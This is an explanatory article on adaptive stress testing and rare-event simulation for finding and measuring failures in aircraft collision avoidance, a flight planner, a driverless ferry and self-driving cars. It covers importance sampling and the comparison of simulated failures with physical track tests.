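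The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instructions from ACAS X, and could still make them turn while they were following one. For encounters between two aircraft, the disturbance model came from radar recordings of American airspace. The simulated pilots always obeyed, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three for later ones, and the sensors made no errors.

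Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near collisions in 18. They also ran random simulation on two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time, and it found none. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs for each, their search found near collisions in 25. These counts can't be used to estimate how often ACAS X fails, partly because the aircraft started in positions likely to lead to trouble.

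Several failures depended on bad timing. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The climb therefore started from below the other aircraft and brought the two closer together. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but because of the pilot's delay, the reversal came too late.

Other failures involved very fast turns or descents. In some, a pilot maneuvered in the wrong direction during the response delay before following the advisory, although ACAS X resolved most encounters of this kind. Most failures had several causes.

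In another group, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated toward the other. The designers could guard against this by making ACAS X intervene earlier, but that could easily do more harm than it prevents. The system would issue more alerts in encounters that would have ended safely, and reducing unnecessary alerts was one of the reasons for replacing TCAS. Lee and colleagues also thought these maneuvers were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier warning that real pilots receive about nearby traffic.

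The most useful discovery was a flaw in how ACAS X coordinates three aircraft. It coordinates them in pairs, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In the failures that AST found, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this flaw, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

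### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

Engineers often want to know whether a new system fails where the old one would not. Lee and colleagues' method for finding such cases, *differential* adaptive stress testing, runs two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. The adversary scores well when the aircraft using ACAS X come close together and those using TCAS stay far apart. As before, it loses points for unlikely disturbances.

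They searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the search, they found 39 runs with a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The 28 came from only 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22. These smaller counts are more informative because runs from the same starting situation may be nearly identical. Neither comparison measures relative risk in normal flight.

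ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, a design tradeoff that avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending rapidly. In some encounters, TCAS prevented a near collision by alerting sooner. TCAS had trouble when two aircraft approached at nearly the same altitude. In one encounter, its instructions arrived just as the aircraft crossed, so obeying them brought the aircraft back together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, and the delayed responses led to two more crossings and a near collision.

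The better evidence that ACAS X is safer comes from large sets of simulated encounters that MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated. The probability of a near collision was 17% to 54% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, depending on the set. In the largest set, of 75 million encounters, the probability was 4.4 per 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 per 10,000 with ACAS X. These figures are for version 0.10.3, a development version that Lee and colleagues also used in the differential tests.

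Lee and colleagues do not attribute this improvement to AST. ACAS X has completely different internal logic from TCAS and a better method of tracking other aircraft. Either difference could explain a large reduction in risk without adversarial testing.

### What the developers did with the findings

Lee and colleagues gave their results to the ACAS X team and say the results contributed to the certification case. RTCA, an American organization that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues acknowledge in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that AST was only one of several approaches to analyzing near collisions.

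Lee and colleagues do not name any change that the developers made because of an AST finding. The 18 two-aircraft failures came from version 0.8.5. Replaying them on version 0.10.3 would have been an easy way to check whether any had disappeared, but Lee and colleagues report no such test.

The record is similar for ACAS sXu, a version for small drones. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, and found that this performed much better. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023) reports that an adversary caused failures at a rate of 97%. It aimed to give the developers tools to inform their work. *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* says the failures found in ACAS sXu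 were useful for refining it, but doesn't say what changed.

There appears to be no public record of an AST finding leading to a specific change in any version of ACAS X, though the developers may have made such changes without publishing them. The best-known application of AST provides evidence that the method finds failures and that developers received the results, but not that it made the product safer.

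### A flight planner and a ferry

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested the part of a commercial flight management system, then still in development, that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. The adversary chose waypoints and winds for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A failure occurred when the length of a turn in the flight path differed from the length calculated from the turn's angle and radius.

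Moss and colleagues compared AST with random simulation and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling toward the runs that came closest to failure. They also sampled routes from a navigational database, the developers' usual source of test cases. Each method had 5,000 runs.

| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| AST | 4,394 | Run 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
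| Random simulation | 5 | Run 128 |
| Routes from the database | 0 | None |

AST produced almost 900 times as many failures as random simulation, but that figure greatly exaggerates its advantage. It found its first failure only about twice as early, and after roughly 500 runs it began to exploit failures it had already found. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cases may differ only slightly.

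Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, which the disturbance model allows but rarely produces. AST also found a kind of failure that the other methods missed, in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. A simple check for duplicate waypoints would not catch it. In one example, two waypoints about 486 feet apart led to a turn that continued for about three nautical miles past its intended end.

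It is less clear how much these failures matter in practice. Moss and colleagues treat the database routes as a stand-in for real ones, and none of the 5,000 failed. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate on such routes is below 0.06% with 95% confidence. Moss and colleagues say that seeing each failure's effect on a flight would require running it through the full flight management system. They passed the failures to the system's engineers but report no repairs.

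Vatle and colleagues applied AST to an earlier version of the navigation software for milliAmpere 2, a driverless passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry follows a fixed path and avoids other boats only by changing speed. The adversary steered those boats and added errors to the ferry's estimates of their positions.

In 50,000 runs, an adversary that could see the simulator's state and set the disturbances directly caused 4,493 failures. One that controlled only the seeds, without seeing the state, caused 4,035, about 10% fewer. This makes the second approach useful when a company doesn't want to reveal its software. Vatle and colleagues did not include random simulation in this comparison, so it is unclear how many of the failures required a learned adversary. They also counted a collision whenever the ferry came within a safety margin of another boat, so some of the recorded collisions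 may have been near misses.

### Unavoidable crashes

At first, most of the ferry's failures were collisions in which another boat rammed it while it was standing still. Vatle and colleagues compared these to kamikaze attacks and changed the definition of failure so that the ferry had to be moving.

Requiring the ferry to be moving ruled out only some of the unavoidable crashes. In one of the remaining collisions, a boat traveling at 4.6 meters per second turned toward the ferry seven seconds before impact. Even at its top speed of 1.2 meters per second, the ferry could have moved only about eight meters in that time, which wasn't enough to avoid the crash.

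Penalizing unlikely disturbances doesn't solve the problem either. The penalty makes the adversary choose the most likely failure, but if every failure it can reach involves reckless behavior by someone else, the most likely one will too. This should become more common as the system under test improves, because engineers will have already fixed the failures the system could have avoided.

A more general remedy is *reward augmentation*, in which engineers add their knowledge of the task to the reward. They might give the adversary extra reward if the car being tested was following too closely or failed to yield before the crash. The search then favors failures that the car helped to cause. But engineers must decide in advance what counts as the car's fault, and a car can obey every rule yet miss an easy chance to avoid a crash.

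Differential testing is another way to filter out unavoidable crashes. If TCAS succeeds in an encounter where ACAS X fails, that suggests a better response was possible, but doesn't prove it, because the simulated pilots may behave differently once the two systems give different instructions.

### Finding the same failure repeatedly

AST's reward favors the single most likely failure, so its results naturally become repetitive. Lipkis and Agogino explain that with enough training, the highest-scoring runs all become minor variations of the best one. Tree search also starts over for each initial situation. Engineers can run it from many situations to try to find different failures, but each search starts without reusing what the others found.

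Reward augmentation can also help here by giving the adversary points for a run that differs from earlier failures. Lipkis and Agogino instead train an adversary that works from many starting situations, and they use the failures it finds to generate more. In the simplest version of their method, they recenter the disturbance model on a known failure, then draw new runs from that model.

Lipkis and Agogino's method has to keep different kinds of failure separate. Suppose a strong wind from either the left or the right can push an aircraft off a runway. If the simulator switched at random between the two during a landing, they would tend to cancel out. The method therefore picks one known failure at the start of each run and draws the whole run from the model centered on that failure.

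More recent work makes variety an explicit goal. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses tests that are easier to run, such as simulations, to choose scenarios for a limited number of tests on the target system. It looks for failures that are likely and different from one another. In tests on self-driving, robot manipulation and a four-legged robot, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. That is a much smaller gain than in the flight planner study, but this method is meant to find different kinds of failure instead of the same kind repeatedly.

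### Dependence on the disturbance model

In the ACAS X study, the simulated pilots always obeyed instructions after a response delay. In reality, 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend, according to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, an aviation news outlet.

If the adversary could make a pilot ignore an instruction to climb, and the probability of that were 35%, it would lose only about one point for doing so, compared with nine for the sudden dive in the invented example. Encounters with pilots who ignore instructions might then replace many of the exotic maneuvers at the top of the list. A better disturbance model could change which failures engineers choose to fix, even if ACAS X stayed the same.

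The likelihoods that AST calculates are also easy to misread. One of the ACAS X failures had a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is a probability density for one exact sequence of maneuvers. Even an ordinary flight has a tiny density when every movement is specified precisely, so the low value doesn't show that the failure would never happen. Lipkis and Agogino warn that such values can make a system seem exceptionally safe. Estimating the actual failure rate is a separate statistical problem.

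More accurate simulators can reduce some of these errors, but they are usually slower, and AST needs thousands of runs. The *backward algorithm* reduces the computation needed by starting with a failure from a fast, less accurate simulator. Suppose the fast simulator produces a crash after 30 seconds. In the accurate simulator, the adversary begins at second 28 and learns to cause the crash from there. It then begins at second 26, and so on back to the start. Lipkis and Agogino point out that this kind of retraining concentrates on perfecting known failures. The algorithm also can't correct a disturbance model that is wrong in both simulators.

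Engineers can also limit the adversary to more plausible behavior. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that earlier maritime searches let the adversary adjust other vessels' movements so often that they followed jerky paths or steered continually toward their target. In the new method, each of two adversarial ships chooses at most five waypoints, can't turn more than 30 degrees at any of them, and must keep moving toward its destination.

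Sitorus and colleagues tested three learning algorithms in the same 100 traffic situations they used for training, although they say the adversary also works in other encounters. The best algorithm caused collisions in 68 of the 100 situations, and the others in 58 and 54. An earlier version of the method, with only one adversarial ship, had found near collisions but no actual ones.

Smoother paths may still be unlikely. The reward includes points for steering toward an interception, and its penalty for sharp changes of direction comes from a bell curve that the researchers chose. The search therefore gives less information about which collisions are most likely than the ACAS X study, which used a disturbance model derived from radar data.

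Sitorus and colleagues also found that they could adapt a trained adversary to work against a different version of the collision avoidance system. This could reduce the work of retesting a system after each repair. But an adversary trained on the old version may keep searching where that version was weak and miss new failures that the repair introduced.

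## Simulated crash rates measured with adversarial traffic

Engineers can use importance sampling to estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic from the crashes an adversary causes. They count each crash as a small fraction of one, and the fraction is smaller the more the adversary raised the probability of that crash.

### Weighting the crashes

Let P(x) be the probability of a complete run x under the traffic model, which serves as the disturbance model here. Let q(x) be the probability of the same run when the adversary is in control. The run's weight is the *likelihood ratio*, W(x) = P(x)/q(x). After n runs with the adversary, the estimated crash rate is

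(1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × C(xᵢ)

where C(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each time step, and a step at which the adversary leaves the traffic alone has a ratio of 1.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one ordinary run out of 10,000, and half of those runs end in a crash. The true crash rate is 5 in 100,000. An adversary makes the car ahead brake hard in one run out of ten, so each hard-braking run has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. In 1,000 runs there are about 50 crashes, which together count as 0.05 of a crash. Dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of 5 in 100,000. Ordinary traffic would produce about one crash in 20,000 runs.

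The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average over many repetitions, if q(x) is above zero for every run that could happen in ordinary traffic and end in a crash. If the adversary never lets a car drift out of its lane, the estimate leaves out crashes caused by drifting, and the results don't show that they are missing.

An unbiased estimate of the crash rate can still be far off in almost every test. Suppose drifting cars cause another 5 crashes per 100,000 ordinary runs, but the adversary produces such a crash only once in a million runs. Each of these crashes then has a weight of 50. A test of 1,000 runs will almost always miss them and give an estimate of about half the true rate. About one test in a thousand will include one and give an estimate of about 500 times the true rate, which brings the average over many tests up to the correct value.

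Adaptive stress testing is therefore a poor way to measure risk, because it concentrates on the most likely failure. The ideal adversary would cause a crash in every run and produce each kind of crash in the same proportion as ordinary traffic does. Every run would then have the same weight, equal to the crash rate, so one run would be enough to measure the rate exactly. Nobody can build this adversary without already knowing the crash rate, but researchers have found several ways to approximate it.

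### Rare-event simulation

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a car under test and five others on about two kilometers of California highway. They trained neural networks to imitate drivers in recorded traffic, then used the cross-entropy method to shift the simulated traffic toward dangerous situations. The other cars then boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation.

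O'Kelly and colleagues used time to collision as their safety measure and calculated it from the center of the car, which made sideswipes look more dangerous than front or rear collisions. As a result, their dangerous events included many sideswipes.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one run in ten comes fairly close to a crash, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on, six stages are enough to measure a probability of one in a million. At each stage, the algorithm discards the safest runs and replaces them with altered copies of more dangerous ones.

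Norden and colleagues applied this method to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program from Comma AI, and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles of simulated highway. This took about a hundredth as many simulations as standard methods. OpenPilot had by then driven more than 10 million miles on real highways. At the estimated rate, it would have failed about 8,000 times, yet the researchers mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Both may be true, because a human driver supervises OpenPilot and can take over. That supervision also makes it hard to check a simulated failure rate for the software alone against real-world driving.

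Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues later made the sampling more efficient in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020). They replaced the sharp cutoffs between stages with gradual ones, so that the algorithm could calculate which small changes would make a run more dangerous. They assumed that the traffic model was known, and pointed out that their method can therefore find only failures that the model allows.

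### Learned failure predictors

These methods need a score for how close each run came to failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead recorded only whether each run failed. Their simulated humanoid robot typically fell about once in 110,000 runs. A neural network would need many examples of falls to learn what caused them, and collecting that many would take far more runs than the 300,000 used to train the robot.

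The researchers solved this problem with data from earlier in training, when the robot fell much more often. They used these runs to train a neural network to predict the probability of failure, f(x), for each starting position x. The predictions could be far too high for the finished robot and still be useful, as long as the positions that were hardest for the early versions remained the hardest.

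To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of starting positions at random from the distribution P(x) and tested the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, f(x), repeating this until the robot fell. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled positions in proportion to P(x) × √f(x) and weighted the results. The square root gives the estimate the lowest variance when the same starting position doesn't always lead to the same outcome. Errors in f make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as f never reaches zero.

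| Task | Random testing | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Find one failure, simulated racing car | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Estimate failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |
| Estimate failure rate, racing car | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |

The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the testing needed to measure the failure rate by a factor of only 34. One difficult starting position is enough to find a failure, but an accurate estimate requires samples of every important kind of difficult position. If the predictor underrates the risk of one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, as with the drifting cars. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but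 reply that random testing on a practical budget would often find no failures at all.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Traffic is harder because the adversary acts throughout a run. A simulated car may change maneuver ten times a second, and very few of these changes affect whether the car under test crashes. Training the adversary requires identifying which changes contributed to a crash, but noise from the others can obscure them.

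In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) removed *uncritical* states from the training data. These are states in which nothing the surrounding cars do next would change the expected probability of a crash. They then joined the remaining critical states together as if they were consecutive. In practice, they decided which states to keep by roughly calculating whether a crash could happen within about a second.

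Dense reinforcement learning trains an adversary only on critical states. Skipping the other states provably leaves the average training signal unchanged and never increases its variance. Under a further assumption, defended only for the early stages of training, keeping 1% of the states cuts the variance to 1% or less of its original value. In one experiment, the adversary's goal was to cause as many crashes as possible. It learned to cause crashes when dense reinforcement learning discarded 99.3% of the time steps, while an adversary trained on all the data made no progress.

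In the adversary used to measure crash rates, the neural network sets only the probability that one car makes a particular move. At each critical moment, the rough calculation selects the most dangerous nearby car and the move it might make, and all other cars follow the traffic model. The move's probability stays between 0.001 and 0.999, so the selected car can always behave normally instead.

The reward comes from the variance of the final estimate. For an unbiased estimate, this variance is lowest when the average of C(x) × W(x)² is lowest. Feng and colleagues turned this into a reward for each training run:

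r(x) = −C(x) × W_q(x) × W_b(x)

Here W_q is the run's weight under the adversary in training, and W_b is its weight under the policy that generated the run. A run without a crash scores zero, and every crash lowers the score. The penalty is small if the adversary makes that crash much more likely than ordinary traffic does, and large if the adversary rarely produces it.

This reward can fail if the adversary generates its own training data, because the adversary can stop producing the most heavily penalized crashes. Those crashes then disappear from the data, and the adversary is no longer penalized for leaving them out. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the adversary caused more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They therefore generated the training data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous move 1% of the time.

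### Why 10,000 crashes count as half a crash

In the main simulation, each test covered 400 meters of two-lane highway.

| | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Raw crashes per test | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Approximate number of crashes | 37 | 10,100 |
| Average weight of a crash | 1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tests needed for the chosen precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

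The raw crash rate in adversarial traffic is about 20,000 times the ordinary rate. For the two to agree, each adversarial crash must have an average weight of 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is the ordinary rate divided by the adversarial one. The 10,100 adversarial crashes then count as about half a crash in total, and dividing that by 3.15 million tests gives the ordinary rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷.

Feng and colleagues wanted a 90% confidence interval that extended no more than 30% on either side of the estimated crash rate. With ordinary traffic, this requires about 30 crashes ((1.645/0.3)²), which takes 190 million tests. With the adversary, 91,000 tests were enough on average, about 2,100 times fewer.

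That is a large saving, but only about a tenth of what the raw crash rates suggest. If every adversarial crash had the same weight, 30 crashes would again be enough, requiring about 9,400 tests. But the weights were unequal, so a few crashes had a large influence on the estimate, and it took nearly 300 crashes to average this out. The comparison also leaves out the simulation needed to train the adversary.

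The reduction in testing was similar in other settings. The adversary cut the number of tests needed by a factor of about 2,400 at a simulated German roundabout and 940 for 25-kilometer trips. It also worked on a second driving program without retraining, cutting the number by a factor of about 1,000.

### A real car in virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving program Autoware, at two test tracks in Michigan. One was a four-kilometer highway loop at the American Center for Mobility, and the other was Mcity, a set of urban streets the University of Michigan built for testing. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the real car by radio with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The simulator also tracked the real car, so the virtual cars could respond to it and try to cause a crash.

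The crash rate estimate reached the chosen precision after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. The researchers calculated that ordinary virtual traffic would have needed about 25 million tests on the loop and 21 million at Mcity. The reduction was much larger than in the simulations, but these tests also used a simpler traffic model. With the detailed model, even adversarial traffic would have needed around 10,000 laps, which was too many for an academic group.

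These tests included the real car's steering, braking and delays. They didn't test whether the car could detect other vehicles, because it received their positions by radio. They also didn't show whether a crash with a virtual car would happen with a physical one.

### What "unbiased" means

In this study, "unbiased" means that the estimate has the same expected value as one from ordinary simulated traffic. The simulations support this, although ordinary traffic produced only 37 crashes, enough to confirm the rate to within about 27%. The estimate matches the crash rate on real roads only if the traffic model is correct. Feng and colleagues argue that their model can represent real-world safety because they built it from large sets of driving data, but they did not compare their results with on-road crash rates.

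The confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the traffic model. If real drivers brake hard five times as often as they do in the model, the true rate of crashes from hard braking may be five times the estimate. Running more tests would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. Engineers who later obtain a better traffic model can sometimes recalculate the weights without repeating the runs, but only if the adversary produced enough of the events that are likely under the new model.

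O'Kelly and colleagues warn that an estimated crash probability is meaningful only if researchers can estimate how other drivers behave. But they add that an adversary can still find dangerous situations when the traffic model is inaccurate.

The behavior that leads to crashes matters most but is the hardest to model, because ordinary driving data contain very few crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes biases in how existing simulations represent human behavior, vehicle motion and the frequency of different crashes, and uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated traffic. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes learning from near misses as well, because estimates based on crashes alone are very sensitive to chance. But this also depends on an accurate model of which near misses were likely to become crashes.

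### Fitting the traffic to crash records

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan try to make the traffic model match real crash statistics. They give each simulated driver a small chance of failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while, then adjust the probabilities of different human errors until the simulated crashes resemble the recorded ones.

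*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that traffic made up only of simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu and colleagues say this confirms the simulation's fidelity, but they had tuned the model to crash statistics, so a close match was expected. Predicting the crash rate in a city whose records they had not used would be more convincing.

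The adversary in this study uses a formula, not reinforcement learning. For each possible move by a nearby car, it multiplies the probability of the move by the estimated chance that the move would cause a crash. It then adds up the results for each car, selects the car with the highest total, and makes that car's dangerous moves much more likely.

Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity with Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware received the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out any crashes that faulty perception would have caused.

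This is very different from the 2023 result at the same site. If it took 21 million tests in ordinary traffic to produce 30 crashes, the Lincoln's estimated rate was about 1.4 crashes per million tests. For that to equal 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, each test would have to be less than three feet long. The two studies used different versions of Autoware and different traffic models, and the published figures don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. But with a gap this large, a simulated crash rate means little without a description of the traffic that produced it.

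### Ranking failures and measuring repairs

Estimated crash rates help engineers decide what to repair, because they can add up the weights for each kind of crash. Suppose an adversary finds 1,000 sideswipes, each with a weight of one in a million, and ten rear-end crashes, each with a weight of one in a thousand. The rear-end crashes contribute ten times as much to the crash rate, even though the adversary found far fewer of them. Norden and colleagues complain that falsification often returns exotic failures without showing which ones deserve attention.

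Pass-or-fail tests have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues also tested Autoware.Universe on 14 driving skills, failing it on any skill where it had a collision. It failed both unprotected left turns, where it collided in 2.6% of cases, and handling pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, where it collided in 79%. These percentages don't measure the risk on the road either, because the researchers deliberately included more of the difficult cases.

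Engineers can also estimate the crash rate before and after a repair. Unlike replaying the original failure, this can reveal whether the repair caused new failures. Uesato and colleagues made a similar comparison of 50 versions of their humanoid from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 never fell, so those results gave no way to choose among them. With the learned predictor, the researchers could identify a version that was more than three times as reliable as the typical choice from random testing.

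Small improvements are much harder to detect. If the estimates before and after a repair each have a margin of error of 30%, the margin on their ratio is about 42%, too wide to detect a 20% reduction in crashes. Reducing each margin to 5% takes 36 times as many tests. In the highway simulation, that is about 3.3 million tests per version with the adversary, or nearly 7 billion in ordinary traffic.

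If the old adversary misses new failures after a repair, the estimated crash rate will usually be too low, making the repair look better than it is. Retraining the adversary reduces this risk, but replaying old failures doesn't. Uesato and colleagues found that a humanoid no longer fell from any of the starting positions that had made it fall during training, but still fell from others.

The Michigan study led to the repair of a fault in Autoware.Universe, which sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after changing its path to avoid an entering car. The researchers reported the problem, and the developers fixed it. Liu and colleagues give no crash rate for the repaired version. In a 2025 preprint of the study, also titled *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) report excluding runs in which the car got stuck,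 so the repaired fault probably contributed little to the measured crash rate. Another fault caused several crashes because the program didn't slow down for aggressive drivers entering a roundabout until they were already in its path. The researchers report no repair for that fault.

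## Comparisons of simulated failures with physical tests

The adversaries in the preceding studies caused failures in simulation, and even the real Lincoln in Michigan collided only with virtual cars. To check whether a simulated failure also happens in the real world, engineers can restage it with a physical car and a physical object in its path. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California.

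### A pedestrian who hesitates

The researchers first made a digital copy of one of the site's urban areas. They drove around the area collecting laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs, turned the scans into a three-dimensional model, and used the photographs to color the model's surfaces. Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, controlled both the simulated car and the real one.

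In every test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road at one meter per second, stops partway, and then walks on. Three numbers distinguish one test from another:

- how long after the car sets off the pedestrian starts to walk (7 to 15 seconds)
- how far the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 meters)
- how long the pedestrian stands still (1 to 3 seconds)

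Fremont and colleagues drew each of these numbers uniformly at random from its range. They called a run unsafe if the center of the car came within 2.5 meters of the center of the pedestrian. The car's center is 2.1 meters from its front bumper but 0.95 meters from its side, so a run could count as unsafe without being a near miss.

In the falsification behind the GoMentum tests, the pedestrian followed a fixed plan, and no adversary learned from earlier runs how to cause a collision. Failures found by a learned adversary might carry over to the track less often, because training rewards the adversary for causing crashes by any means, including exploiting simulator errors. Researchers have reproduced a learned adversary's attack on a real legged robot, but the GoMentum results don't show whether failures found this way would also occur in real cars.

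About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests for the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones with settings similar to those of unsafe tests, and two far from any failure. They left out a group of unsafe tests with long starting delays because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

On the track, a motor pulled a platform carrying the dummy across the road. The platform couldn't start itself after a set delay, so a team member started it by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs.

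### Five runs out of eight

| Test | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
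| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Fremont and colleagues repeated only seven simulated tests on a track, two that had been unsafe in simulation and five that had been safe. They ran the two unsafe tests 8 times in total, and 5 of those runs (62.5%) were unsafe. In one of those 5, the car hit the dummy. They ran the five safe tests 15 times in total, and 14 of those runs (93.3%) were safe.

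With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, at 24% to 91% for the unsafe tests and 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones. Even these intervals assume that the runs were independent, although several repeated the same test. Under the same assumption, a simulator with no predictive value would produce results at least this good less than 1% of the time. So the simulator probably had some predictive value, but the study is too small to show whether most of the failures it predicted would occur on the track.

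The simulated distance also predicted the distance on the track poorly. The third marginal test had a larger simulated distance than one of the two safe tests, but in its first track run the car came within 1.94 meters of the dummy.

### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Some of the disagreement came from staging the tests imperfectly, for example by starting the dummy a little early or late. To separate this from errors in the simulator, the researchers simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the conditions recorded on the track. They compared the paths with a measure that counts a difference of one meter the same as a difference of one second. At the worst point, the real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 units, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4.

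The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

They also used the car's logs to find the cause of each unsafe track run. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between yielding and going first.

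Two runs of the same test failed, one because of faulty detection and the other because of faulty planning. Fixing one cause could therefore leave the other in place. The researchers don't report any repairs.

### Tests that don't repeat

This variation makes it harder to confirm a repair by rerunning the failed test. The two unsafe tests passed in three of their eight track runs without any repair. At that rate, a single rerun would pass 37.5% of the time even after an ineffective software change. It would take four passes in a row to reduce that chance to about 2%.

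Simulated tests can also be *flaky*, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail when nothing has changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that physics calculations, image rendering and the order in which parallel processes finish can all cause this. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), researchers discarded the 1% to 5% of their simulated tests that were flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of the scenarios in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, to be potentially flaky.

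When real failures are rare, even slight flakiness can produce more false failures than real ones. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 tests always fail, and that a glitch makes each of the others fail 1% of the time. Running all 10,000 once would produce about 120 failures, about 100 of them glitches. Rerunning those 120 tests would weed out nearly all the glitches and require only about 1% more runs.

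Repeating a test doesn't help if the simulator makes the same error every time, but engineers can try a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes prioritizing tests that have the same outcome in two simulators. This seems a sensible way to choose which failures to investigate first, but two simulators can produce the same wrong result because they share a faulty assumption. The method could also discard a real failure that only the better simulator reproduces.

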